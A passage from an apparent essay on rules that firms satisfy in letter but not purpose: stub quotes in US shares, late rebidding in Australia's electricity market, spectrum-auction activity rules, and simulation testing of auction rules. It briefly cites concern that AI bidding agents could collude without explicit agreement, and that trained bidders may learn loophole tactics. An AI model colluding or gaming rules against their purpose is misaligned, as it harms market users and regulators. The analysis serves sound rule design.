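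But people disagree about purposes, as they did over ATTac-2000, which looked up its opponents on the competition's website before each game. The server did not provide this information to agents. Stone and colleagues mention ethical objections to the lookup, but not who raised them or why.

Both sides have a reasonable case. An objector could say that the server left out the names because agents were meant to play without them. Stone and colleagues could reply that the organisers had made the list public and that no rule prohibited reading it. Stone and colleagues evidently did not see secrecy as essential to the game, because they later proposed letting agents watch one another's bids during play.

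The lookup probably had little effect on the result. In every finals game and all but one semi-final game, ATTac-2000 found enough high bidders that it used its forecasts of high hotel prices, so an agent that always used those forecasts would have behaved differently in only one game.

Even when everyone agrees on the purpose, a bidder may lose by respecting it. In the 2000 travel game, serious early bids were risky for the agent that made them and would have helped the organisers only if several agents had made them. Such cooperation probably requires an enforceable agreement or rule.

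### Stub quotes in US shares

Market makers are firms that stand ready to buy and sell a share so that other investors have somebody to trade with. US markets required them to keep up a two-sided quote, meaning a buying price and a selling price. A market maker that didn't want to trade could have its software offer to buy at one cent and sell at $100,000.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010) calls these prices stub quotes and explains that market makers used them to "nominally comply" with the requirement. Like a token bid, a stub quote cost almost nothing, because nobody would choose to sell a share for a cent if other investors were offering $40.

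On 6 May 2010, a 20-minute rout briefly erased $862 billion in value, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC bans stub quotes blamed for flash-crash losses* (2010). When the better offers to buy some shares ran out, sell orders reached the stub quotes, and some shares sold for as little as one cent.

The SEC approved a ban that November, and it took effect on 6 December. Market makers had to keep their quotes within a set percentage of the best price in the market. Langton's *SEC approves new rule blocking market maker 'stub quotes'* (2010) puts that percentage at 8% to 30%, depending on several criteria. According to The TRADE, a quote could drift a further 1.5% from the best price before the market maker had to replace it.

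For example, if the best offer to buy a share is $50 and the limit is 8%, a market maker must offer at least $46. It can leave that quote in place until the best offer rises above about $50.83, at which point the quote is more than 9.5% below the best offer.

Stub quotes come close to meeting all four conditions for purpose-defeating compliance. They satisfied the wording of the rule, were much cheaper than serious quotes, and left investors with nobody to trade with at a sensible price. The evidence of the rule's purpose is weakest, because the SEC described the compliance as nominal only after the crash. Still, it is hard to see why a rule would require market makers to post prices at which they never expected to trade.

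The regulators dealt with the problem by changing the rule's wording. After the ban, a one-cent bid for a $40 share was a breach whatever the bidder intended, and a computer could detect it. The proposal seems to have been uncontroversial, since the SEC received no comments on it.

The ban did not require anyone to quote a competitive price. At the widest limit, the lowest permitted bid for a $40 share rose from one cent to $28, and a market maker could still bid $28 in the hope that nobody would accept. The limits also follow the best price, so they don't stop a share from falling step by step. The announcements from 2010 show that the new wording made the old tactic a breach, but they couldn't show how firms quoted afterwards, so they aren't evidence that market makers became more willing to trade.

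### Late rebidding in Australia

In Australia's National Electricity Market, generators offer electricity in up to ten price bands for the following day. Until shortly before the electricity is needed, they can "rebid" by moving quantities from one band to another. Every five minutes, the market operator's software accepts the cheapest offers that together meet demand. All generators whose offers are accepted are paid the same price, even if they asked for less.

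Until October 2021, the operator averaged the six five-minute prices in each half-hour and paid generators that average for all the electricity they produced in that time. One short price spike could therefore be very profitable.

The Federal Court of Australia describes such a spike in *Stillwater Pastoral Company Pty Ltd v Stanwell Corporation Ltd* (2024). On the hot afternoon of 18 February 2016, the forecast price in Queensland for the half-hour ending at 4 p.m. was A$299.95 per megawatt-hour. At 3:26 p.m. the state-owned generator CS Energy moved 250 megawatts from that price band to one at A$13,800. The price for the first five minutes of the half-hour jumped to A$12,700.30. CS Energy then moved the same 250 megawatts to the A$0 band. The average price for the half-hour was A$2,143.40, so the prices for the other five five-minute intervals must have averaged about A$32.

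A rebid that arrives just before the price is set gives competitors little or no time to respond. Australia's competition authority saw this danger when it approved the market's original rules in 1997. It first proposed to ban rebids in the last three half-hours before delivery, but decided against it because a ban might distort the market and raise costs.

### A rule about sincerity

The authorities introduced a good-faith rule in 2002. It required generators to make each offer or rebid with a genuine intention to honour it if the "material conditions and circumstances" behind it did not change. A breach could cost a generator up to $1 million.

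The rule's purpose was on record before the disputes. The body that proposed the rule wanted more reliable price forecasts and fewer rebids made too late for others to respond. It was particularly concerned about generators that reacted late to something they had known about well beforehand.

But the wording covered whether a generator intended to honour its rebid, not when it submitted it. A generator that decided at 3:00 to raise its price could deliberately wait until 3:25 to rebid, and still meet the test if it intended to honour the rebid when it submitted it. The AEMC later acknowledged that such a delay was "not clearly counter to the existing rules".

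The AER tested the rule in court over eight rebids that Stanwell, Queensland's largest generator, made on 22 and 23 February 2008. Stanwell's traders moved electricity into higher price bands to try to raise the price. The AER argued that they had planned from the start to rebid again if the price did not rise, and so had never really meant to honour the first rebid. In its view, a price that failed to rise was not a change in circumstances.

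Justice Dowsett dismissed the case in 2011. A trader's expectations could be among the circumstances behind a rebid, so the trader could rebid if those expectations proved wrong. A newly published price could also be a change in circumstances, and the operator published one every five minutes. The AER also had to prove that the trader lacked a genuine intention at the moment of each rebid, and a trader could have one while knowing that the bid might have to change later.

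The Federal Court of Australia also refused to admit background documents about the rule's origins, because Justice Dowsett found nothing in them that helped to interpret the wording. The documented purpose therefore did not settle what the rule required. The AER said it was disappointed with the result. The South Australian government thought the decision was inconsistent with the original policy and asked for a new rule.

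### What the late rebids cost

Late rebidding became more common in Queensland, and to some extent in South Australia, in the years before the AEMC changed the rule in 2015. Ernst & Young estimated that in the last quarter of 2014 and the first quarter of 2015, late rebidding added $103.8 million to the cost of contracts traded on the Australian stock exchange to protect buyers against high prices. It assumed that 60% of such contracts were traded there, which gave a total of about $173 million.

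The AEMC admitted that causes are difficult to infer from such correlations. It did not accuse any generator of breaking the rules, and Stanwell and CS Energy denied that there was evidence of misleading late rebids. But the estimate covered only two types of contract over two quarters, so the full cost could have been higher.

If the estimate is roughly right, late rebidding met the first three conditions for purpose-defeating compliance. Generators complied with the wording, the purpose was on record, and the rule did not achieve it. The fourth condition is more doubtful, because generators may have waited for other reasons. Traders rather than software made the rebids in the court cases, so the cases are evidence about blame but not about what bidding software discovers on its own.

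### The rewritten rule

In December 2015 the AEMC replaced the good-faith rule with a prohibition on false or misleading offers. Under the new clause, an offer counts as a statement to the rest of the market that the generator will not change the offer unless it learns that the circumstances behind the offer have changed. A generator that wants to change its offer must do so as soon as practicable. In the example above, the 25-minute wait could now be a breach even if the final rebid was sincere.

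Generators also had to keep records of late rebids, meaning those made from 15 minutes before the half-hour in question onwards. The records had to include the reason for the rebid, when the event that prompted it happened and when the generator learned of that event. A court could consider a pattern of behaviour as well as a single rebid.

The AEMC decided against a fixed deadline for rebids. Late changes let a generator respond to a breakdown or a sudden shift in demand, and the AEMC saw no objective way to define which ones were useful. It called the new rule a proportionate response but did not guarantee that the rule would stop the conduct immediately.

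There is some evidence of improvement. The Australian Energy Council (2018), an industry body, reported that the AEMC had found that late rebidding was not increasing, although rebidding overall had. The AEMC concluded that rebidding helped the market work efficiently but could still be a problem where generators lacked competition.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the new wording, because in June 2017 a Queensland minister had also ordered Stanwell to limit the prices in its rebids. The state owned the company, so it could control the bidder directly instead of relying on the market's rules, which few rule-makers can do.

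### A case under competition law

Stillwater Pastoral, a farming business, sued Stanwell and CS Energy on behalf of electricity users over rebids made between 2012 and June 2017. It accused them of misusing market power to stop competitors from responding.

The Federal Court of Australia dismissed the claim in December 2024. It accepted that the traders hoped to cause price spikes, but held that maximising profit was not a prohibited purpose. Late rebids did not in themselves break the electricity rules, and traders had a legitimate reason to wait because forecasts became more reliable closer to the time.

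The evidence also showed that nine of eleven competing generators had made high-priced rebids that caused price spikes. Such a widespread practice is a bigger problem for a rule-maker than one rogue bidder, but it helped the defendants, because smaller companies could evidently do the same thing without substantial market power.

Stillwater appealed, and at a hearing in March 2026 its lawyers argued that the generators had timed their rebids to make price spikes as large as possible (Sinha, *Stillwater says generators' 'late rebidding' was deliberate in Australian antitrust appeal*, 2026). Stanwell replied that the rebids were rational responses to changing forecasts (Sinha, *Stanwell rejects Stillwater's 'deliberate late rebidding' claim in Australian appeal*, 2026). A bidder could have both motives, which is partly why such cases are hard to prove.

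The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright points out in *A sideshow, yet a good reminder* that later prohibitions on energy market misconduct did not apply to these rebids. The outcome therefore doesn't show how a court would judge similar conduct under those prohibitions.

### Changing what a price spike pays

In 2017 the AEMC decided that the market should pay generators separately for every five minutes. Its *Five Minute Settlement Final Determination* includes the argument that the half-hour average had encouraged strategic late rebidding. The market operator, AEMO, made the switch on 1 October 2021 (*Five Minute Settlements*).

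The prices from February 2016 show what this changes. Suppose three generators can each produce 100 megawatts and can start or stop instantly, and that prices would have been the same under both systems:

| Output during the half-hour | Payment at the half-hour average | Payment at each five-minute price |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megawatts throughout | $107,170 | $107,170 |
| None during the spike, then 100 megawatts for 25 minutes | $89,308 | $1,334 |
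| 100 megawatts during the five-minute spike only | $17,862 | $105,836 |

Under the old system, a generator could withhold electricity during the spike and still earn a high price for the other 25 minutes. Five-minute payment removes almost all of that gain. It also gives batteries and other fast competitors a much stronger reason to supply electricity during the spike, which should help bring the price down.

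However, a company that keeps most of its plant running throughout earns the same under either design, so it can still profit by withholding a small part of its output to raise the price for five minutes. The redesign made one version of the tactic much less profitable, whatever the trader's intention, but did not remove the incentive to raise prices.

No published comparison appears to isolate the effect of the 2021 change on late rebidding. Doing so would be difficult, partly because the market has also gained many batteries and automated bidders.

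### When software makes the rebid

Automated systems now make the vast majority of rebids for batteries and renewable generators, according to the AER's *Automated bidding and utilisation of third-party services Compliance Bulletin* (2026). The AER holds the market participant responsible for every bid, whether a trader, its own program or an outside company's software submits it. An outside company may also be liable if it was involved in a breach.

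This approach avoids the question of whether a program can be guilty. It also gives the principal a reason to care about the rule-maker's purpose, or at least about the risk of a penalty. The AER expects participants to check outside suppliers, monitor their software and keep appropriate oversight. It sees a higher risk where software sends bids directly to the market operator and the participant has no chance to check or adjust them.

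The AER also suggests recording the instructions behind an automated rebid, including its trigger and threshold. A system's own logs are enough if they capture the inputs, decision logic and outputs of each decision. Such records could be better evidence than a trader's memory. If a program received a new forecast at 3:00 and had an instruction to hold its response until 3:25, the log would show the delay and the reason for it.

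A trained bidder might delay without any such instruction. The AER describes automated bidding as the use of "a pre-defined set of instructions or rules", which doesn't obviously fit an agent that has learned its timing from rewards. The agent's log could still show when the forecast arrived and when the agent rebid. Those times could help to prove a breach of the duty to rebid as soon as practicable, but they would be much weaker evidence of intention.

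Opinions differ on what else regulators should do. The Australian Financial Markets Association's submission, *Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline* (2026), recommends learning from how financial markets regulate automated trading. The Justice and Equity Centre's *Submission in response to the AER's consultation paper* (2026) calls for regulators to monitor the risk that AI bidders will collude without an explicit agreement. It also complains that nobody can currently tell a legitimate rebid from one meant simply to increase profit. After the 2024 judgment, it isn't clear that the law draws that distinction.

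The suggestions on records will not bind anyone until the AER amends its rebidding guideline. The AER began a review in March 2026 but has since delayed further revisions until the timetable for a related market reform is clearer.

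## How can a rule be designed and tested against minimal compliance?

Before publishing a rule, a rule-maker can work out the cheapest way to satisfy it and check whether that behaviour would achieve the rule's purpose. The cheapest way to satisfy the inactivity rule of 2000 was for any one of the eight agents to bid $1 about once a minute, which gave no information about demand. A few minutes of work on paper would probably have exposed the problem. Other rules are harder to judge because the cost of a tactic often depends on what the other bidders do.

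### Some possible repairs

The most obvious fix is to raise the minimum increment. In the earlier example of one agent bidding alone, 19 bids kept a hotel auction open and put $16 at risk. If every bid had to beat the ask price by $25, the same tactic would put $400 at risk in each auction and $3,200 in all eight, about as much as a good score for a whole game. But the agent would lose that money only if nobody outbid it, and several agents could share the bidding. A $25 bid would also show only that the bidder was willing to pay $25.

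Larger steps hurt honest bidders too. Someone willing to pay $40 for a room can't bid if the next allowed price is $50. *Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* notes that bigger steps shorten an auction but give bidders less feedback on prices. The phone company Telus raised this objection when Canada proposed steps of 10% to 20% for a sale of radio frequencies.

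Removing an auction's fixed closing time discourages late bidding but makes the auction longer, and it fails if the organisers have to cap the length. An unpredictable closing time avoids that problem but may cut bidders off early. The agents in 2001 still waited until just before the earliest possible close.

A rule-maker can also pay for the behaviour it wants. *Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* considers a seller that refunds some of what bidders spend on staying in an auction. With two bidders, the theory predicts that the seller earns more by refunding only those still present in the last round than by refunding no one. The danger is that recipients perform only the visible act that earns the payment, as Emsland-Stärke did with its starch exports. A reward for early bids would likewise attract token bids, unless an agent had to buy the room to collect it.

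A general good-faith clause can cover unforeseen tactics, but enforcing it may require proof of intent, as in the Australian regulator's failed case against Stanwell.

### Activity rules in spectrum auctions

Activity rules make a bidder's right to bid later depend on bidding now. They are best known from spectrum auctions, in which governments sell licences to use radio frequencies.

In 1994 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) introduced the simultaneous ascending auction, which sells many licences together over a series of rounds and ends when nobody will raise a bid on any of them. This is a soft close for the whole sale. It can take a long time: one US auction lasted 161 rounds and raised $14 billion.

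Without a further rule, a bidder could stay quiet for most of those rounds. Cramton (2009), in *Spectrum Auction Design*, calls this a "snake-in-the-grass strategy" and says the activity rule was meant to address sniping. Ausubel and Baranov (2014), in *Market Design and the Evolution of the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, give the same purpose for the rule and consider it the format's most fundamental innovation.

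The auctioneer gives each licence a number of points, usually based on the population it covers. A bidder's deposit determines the total points of the licences it may bid on at first. After that, the bidder loses any points it doesn't use.

Ausubel and Baranov give the example of a New York licence worth 100 points and a Washington licence worth 25. Suppose a bidder wants both, and the rule says that it can never use more points than it used in the previous round:

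| Round | Points available | Licences it bids on | Points used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | New York and Washington | 125 |
| 2 | 125 | Washington only | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | Washington only, because New York now needs too many points | 25 |

The bidder bid only on Washington in round 2, so it can no longer buy New York at any price. Many auctions are slightly more lenient. Cramton reports that bidders typically have to use between 80% and 100% of their points. With an 80% requirement, this bidder could have kept all 125 points in round 2 by bidding on New York alone.

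A token bid is much less useful under this rule than it was in the hotel auctions, where one agent's dollar bid kept an auction open for everybody. Each spectrum bidder has to protect its own eligibility by bidding on as large a quantity as it may want later, and any of those bids might win. The procedure in the FCC's *Forward Auction Clock Phase* also preserves demand for a licence once it has attracted some, so a bidder may be unable to leave until a rival takes its place.

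### Parking

Bidders still kept their points without showing which licences they wanted. They bid on others first and moved to their real targets later, a tactic known as parking.

Parking risks the least money where the points are a poor guide to value. The FCC long based a licence's points on bandwidth multiplied by population. Cramton points out that spectrum is much scarcer in New York City than in Montana, and sells for far more per person covered. Suppose a New York licence will eventually sell for $500 million, and a group of rural licences with the same number of points for $100 million. A bidder that wants New York can keep its eligibility by parking on the rural licences. If it can't move its bids elsewhere in time, it is left with licences worth $100 million to somebody else.

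Parking meets the wording of the rule, costs less than bidding openly and works against the rule's documented purpose. It is less clear that parking makes the rule fail. Cramton thinks the rule has worked reasonably well despite parking, and a parked bid still shows how much spectrum a bidder wants, though not where. It is also hard to tell how common parking is, because a parked bid looks like any other until the bidder moves.

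Auction authorities have tried to make the points match values more closely. For its 2016 auction, the FCC based them on "weighted-pops", according to the Federal Register (2015). If the weights follow market prices, a parked point costs about the same everywhere. *Award of available spectrum*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, proposed giving a block of *n* adjacent lots only *n* − 1 points when one of the lots had restrictions on its use. A bidder could not then build up eligibility with a low-value lot.

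### Checking whether bids are consistent

Another approach is to check whether a bidder's choices make sense together. Under a revealed-preference rule, a bidder may switch from package A to package B only if A's price has risen by at least as much as B's since it chose A:

new price of B − old price of B ≤ new price of A − old price of A.

Suppose a bidder chose the rural licences when they cost $50 million and New York cost $100 million. The prices later reach $60 million and $200 million. New York has gone up by $100 million and the rural licences by only $10 million, so the bidder can't switch to New York. A bidder who really preferred the rural licences when New York cost $50 million more would not want New York now that it costs $140 million more.

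This makes parking harder but not impossible. The bidder could still move to New York if rural licence prices had risen faster than New York's, so it would do best to park where it expects strong competition. The rule excludes only bids that contradict one another, so a careful bidder can still misrepresent what it wants if its bids are consistent.

Point-based rules can also restrict honest bidders. If a company first prefers a licence worth 100 points, and a package worth 120 becomes the better buy as prices rise, it no longer has enough points to switch. Cramton shows that a points rule can even lead honest bidders to make misleading bids. The example is a two-stage auction in which prices rise while bidders say how many lots they want, and bidders then submit sealed final bids. Under the rule Ofcom first used, a bidder that cut its request could not later bid more for a larger package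 than that package's price at the time of the cut.

Two bidders compete for two identical lots. One lot is worth 16 to bidder A and 8 to bidder B, and a second adds 2 for either of them. If both asked for the most profitable number of lots at each price, they would each drop to one lot at a price of 2, and the first stage would end. To protect their final bids, they instead ask for the largest number of lots that is still profitable. B asks for two until the price reaches 5, then for one until it reaches 8, and then leaves. The first stage ends with A apparently winning both lots at 8 each. The sealed bids correct this, and each bidder gets one lot for 2, but both received false information about prices in the first stage.

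Cramton had helped to invent the revealed-preference alternative, so the comparison isn't neutral, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The alternative was adopted gradually. In 2014, Ausubel and Baranov reported that Ireland, Australia and Canada had combined points with a revealed-preference test, while recent auctions in the United Kingdom and Slovakia had used points. *Activity Rules for the Combinatorial Clock Auction*, by Ausubel and Cramton, also proposed a balance between points and revealed preference.

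The simplest revealed-preference tests compare two rounds at a time and can leave a bidder with no legal move except to drop out. A stricter test checks the whole history of bids together. Ausubel and Baranov (2020), in *Revealed Preference and Activity Rules in Dynamic Auctions*, proved that this is essentially the only rule that makes demand fall as prices rise, always allows straightforward bidding and never forces a bidder to drop out. Their proof does not show how much a strategic bidder could still gain by hiding its aims.

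### An illustration with hotel rooms

An activity rule for the 15-minute hotel game shows how a rule-maker might search for the cheapest compliant strategy. The numbers are invented.

Suppose each of the eight agents ultimately wants 16 rooms: three in each of the four auctions for the middle nights, and one in each of the four auctions for the first and last nights. Each middle-night auction will then have 24 requests for 16 rooms, a shortage of eight. Early bids serve their purpose if they show this shortage while agents can still change their plans.

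A first version of the rule could be: "At the end of each minute, the server counts the rooms that an agent is in line to win. From then on, the agent may move its bids between auctions but may not bid for more rooms in total."

The cheapest way to comply is to bid $1 for two rooms in every auction. If all eight agents do this, there are exactly 16 bids for the 16 rooms in each auction. Each agent keeps the right to bid for 16 rooms, risks only $16, and doesn't need to bid again until the last minute. At half-time every room costs $1 and there is no visible shortage. This rule is even easier to satisfy than the inactivity rule, which required regular bids.

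A second version keeps the limit on the total and borrows two more features from spectrum auctions. Each minute, the server announces a price for every auction, starting at $10, and agents request rooms at that price. If requests in an auction total more than 16 rooms, its price rises by $25. Once every auction has requests for 16 rooms or fewer, all eight close and the agents must buy the rooms they requested.

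Spreading requests evenly now backfires. If every agent did it, the auctions would close after one minute and nobody would have enough middle-night rooms. But an agent can still park by asking for four rooms in each of the first- and last-night auctions, and move to the middle nights later. If the others ask for what they want, the result depends on how many agents park:

| Agents that park | Requests per middle-night auction | Requests per first- or last-night auction | Visible shortage of middle-night rooms (true figure: 8) |
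|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 21 | 11 | 5 |
| 2 | 18 | 14 | 2 |
| 3 | 15 | 17 | 0 |

If at most two agents park and no agent changes its plans, a middle-night room costs $185 after seven price rises, while rooms on the other nights still cost $10. Agents can therefore tell from the prices by half-time which nights are scarce. If three agents park, the wrong nights look scarce, but those three take a serious risk. If just one other agent reacts to the rising price by giving up its first- and last-night rooms, all the auctions close and each of the three has to buy 16 rooms on the wrong nights.

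Weighting the points better would also help. If a middle-night room counted double, an agent would need 28 points to buy what it wanted. To get them all from first- and last-night rooms, it would have to ask for 28 of those rooms, at an initial cost of $280 instead of $160. Two agents doing this would be enough to raise the price of those rooms.

The second version still has a problem with the time limit. After 14 price rises a room costs $360, but many agents in 2000 bid around $1,000. Some auctions might therefore still have too many requests when the game ends, so the organisers would need larger price steps or shorter rounds.

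### Choosing what to measure

Checking a rule by hand covers only the tactics the rule-maker thinks of. A fuller test uses simulated bidders to search for others, but the rule-maker first needs a way to measure whether the rule is achieving its purpose.

The share of final demand revealed by half-time is a natural measure if demand is defined carefully. Under the first version of the hotel rule, an agent that bids for two rooms in every auction has already bid for 12 of the 16 rooms it will eventually want. That counts as revealing 75% of its demand, although it hasn't yet looked at its clients' preferences. A better measure is the share of the final shortage visible at half-time, which is zero in this case, because other agents can use it to decide which nights to avoid.

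It also helps to choose the measure and state the expected result before training any bidders, so that the results can't influence either. *Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* follows a similar order, with predictions first, then training, then a separate evaluation of what the bidders learned.

### Empirical game-theoretic analysis

Game theory predicts what people will do when each one's best choice depends on the others' choices. Most realistic auctions are too complicated to solve with equations. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey a method that uses simulations instead. A rule-maker could apply it as follows:

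1. Write the auction's rules as a program.
2. Choose a few plausible bidding strategies.
3. Simulate each combination of strategies many times and calculate every bidder's average profit.
4. Find a combination in which no bidder would gain by switching to another strategy on the list. This is a Nash equilibrium.
5. Search beyond the list for a strategy that earns more against that combination. If there is one, add it and return to step 3.
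6. When the search finds nothing better, measure whether the rule achieves its purpose. Then repeat the process for other versions of the rule.

The first step is easier with a special-purpose language. *Rule-Based Specification of Auction Mechanisms*, by Lochner and Wellman, describes one in which a few lines set the closing rule. In one example, a round ends when no auction in a linked group has received a bid for 50 seconds. A tester could apply that condition to each auction separately and get something like the inactivity rule of 2000.

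*Analyzing Incentives for Protocol Compliance in Complex Domains* (2013) used the method to study whether participants in a computer network would follow a protocol. For the second step, it recommends starting with the most obvious strategies and adding others as the results come in.

The survey includes a small worked example of steps 3 and 4. Three bidders compete for three items, sold one after another by sealed bid, and each winner pays its own bid. A bidder offers 30%, 50% or 70% of what the next item would add to its holdings. The table gives one bidder's average profit over 10,000 simulations of each combination:

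| Its own bid | Both rivals bid 30% | Both rivals bid 50% | Both rivals bid 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 51.5 | 36.9 | 28.0 |
| 50% | 44.2 | 36.8 | 29.9 |
| 70% | 28.9 | 25.6 | 22.0 |

If all three bid 30%, each earns 51.5, and any one that switched alone would earn only 44.2 or 28.9, so this is an equilibrium. If all three bid 70%, any one of them could gain 7.9 by switching to 50%. The largest such gain is called regret, and it is zero in an equilibrium.

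Step 5 is to test a strategy that was not on the list. A bidder that offers 40% against two rivals at 30% earns about 50.5, which is less than 51.5, so the equilibrium holds. In larger games, designers often use reinforcement learning for this search. They train a new bidder against the current equilibrium, add it to the list and solve the game again.

Token bids should turn up at this step. In a test of the inactivity rule, the initial list of strategies might contain only serious early bidding and waiting without bidding. A learner free to choose the time and price of every bid could then find that a few $1 bids combine the advantages of both. It could not find this if the simulation allowed only large bids, as Duffy and Ünver's did.

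Adding strategies can make the apparent solution worse before it gets better. In another example from the survey, a game has four possible strategies. The regret of the apparent solution is 3 after the first is added, 4 after the second and 5 after the third, and it falls to zero only after the fourth. A tester who stopped after three strategies would therefore have a worse solution than one who stopped after the first.

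Rule-makers have already used this method to compare rules, as in the study of storage costs in the supply-chain game. They could also use a computer to search for rules. In *Co-evolutionary auction mechanism design*, Phelps, McBurney and colleagues evolved trading strategies and pricing rules for a simulated electricity market, treating the rules as hosts and the strategies as parasites. They hoped that each would force the other to improve, but warned that such searches often get stuck on mediocre results. Liu and colleagues suggest that regulators could use reinforcement learning to test proposed laws.

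### When simple bidders give the wrong answer

*Understanding Iterative Combinatorial Auction Designs via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* shows why the simulated bidders need to adapt. It compared two versions of a minor rule in spectrum auctions, which applies when several bidders want to give up licences at once and accepting every request would leave some licences unsold. Under one version, the auctioneer processes one bidder's requests at a time. Under the other, it processes individual licences from all the requests in random order.

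The researchers trained pairs of bidders about 500 times under each version. When a bidder's rival had three or more possible sets of values, the licence-by-licence version often led to longer auctions and higher revenue. The bidders had learned to avoid dropping licences at the same moment, because they might then lose one licence without being able to pick up another.

Simple bidders that asked for the most profitable licences at current prices made no such adjustment. With these bidders, the auctions were equally long, and the bidder-by-bidder version raised more revenue. A designer who tested the rule only on simple bidders would therefore have chosen the wrong version for raising revenue. Cramton's simulations of activity rules also used fixed strategies, so they do not show how bidders looking for loopholes would behave.

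### What a passed test does not show

A loophole found in a simulation is real if the program follows the rules correctly. When a search finds nothing, the rule may be sound or the search may have been too weak, and it is hard to tell which.

Results may also not carry over to a slightly different auction. In the spectrum study, a larger game with three bidders, an extra licence and bigger price steps gave the opposite result, with higher revenue under the bidder-by-bidder version. The researchers also had trouble confirming that the bidders had finished learning. For their better method, they could calculate how much bidders could still gain by switching in only 46 of 100 runs within the one-hour limit for each. Real spectrum auctions are larger still, and according to *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025), a study of a Canadian auction, learning-based models could not yet handle realistic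 cases.

Many auctions have more than one equilibrium, so simulated bidders might settle into honest early bidding while real bidders settle into parking. A tester can repeat the training from different starting points and report the range of outcomes, but rare patterns may never appear.

The simulation also leaves things out. An idealised program would miss the server delays that affected the timing of bids in 2000, for example. Real bidders may have aims that the tester did not include, such as making a rival overpay. Wellman and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 survey that the solution of a simplified game usually has no strong theoretical link to the solution of the full game.

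Practice rounds with the actual entrants avoid some of these problems, because people will try things the tester never programmed. The qualifying round of the 2000 competition served as an unplanned trial of this kind, as UATrader was already sending its dummy bids then.
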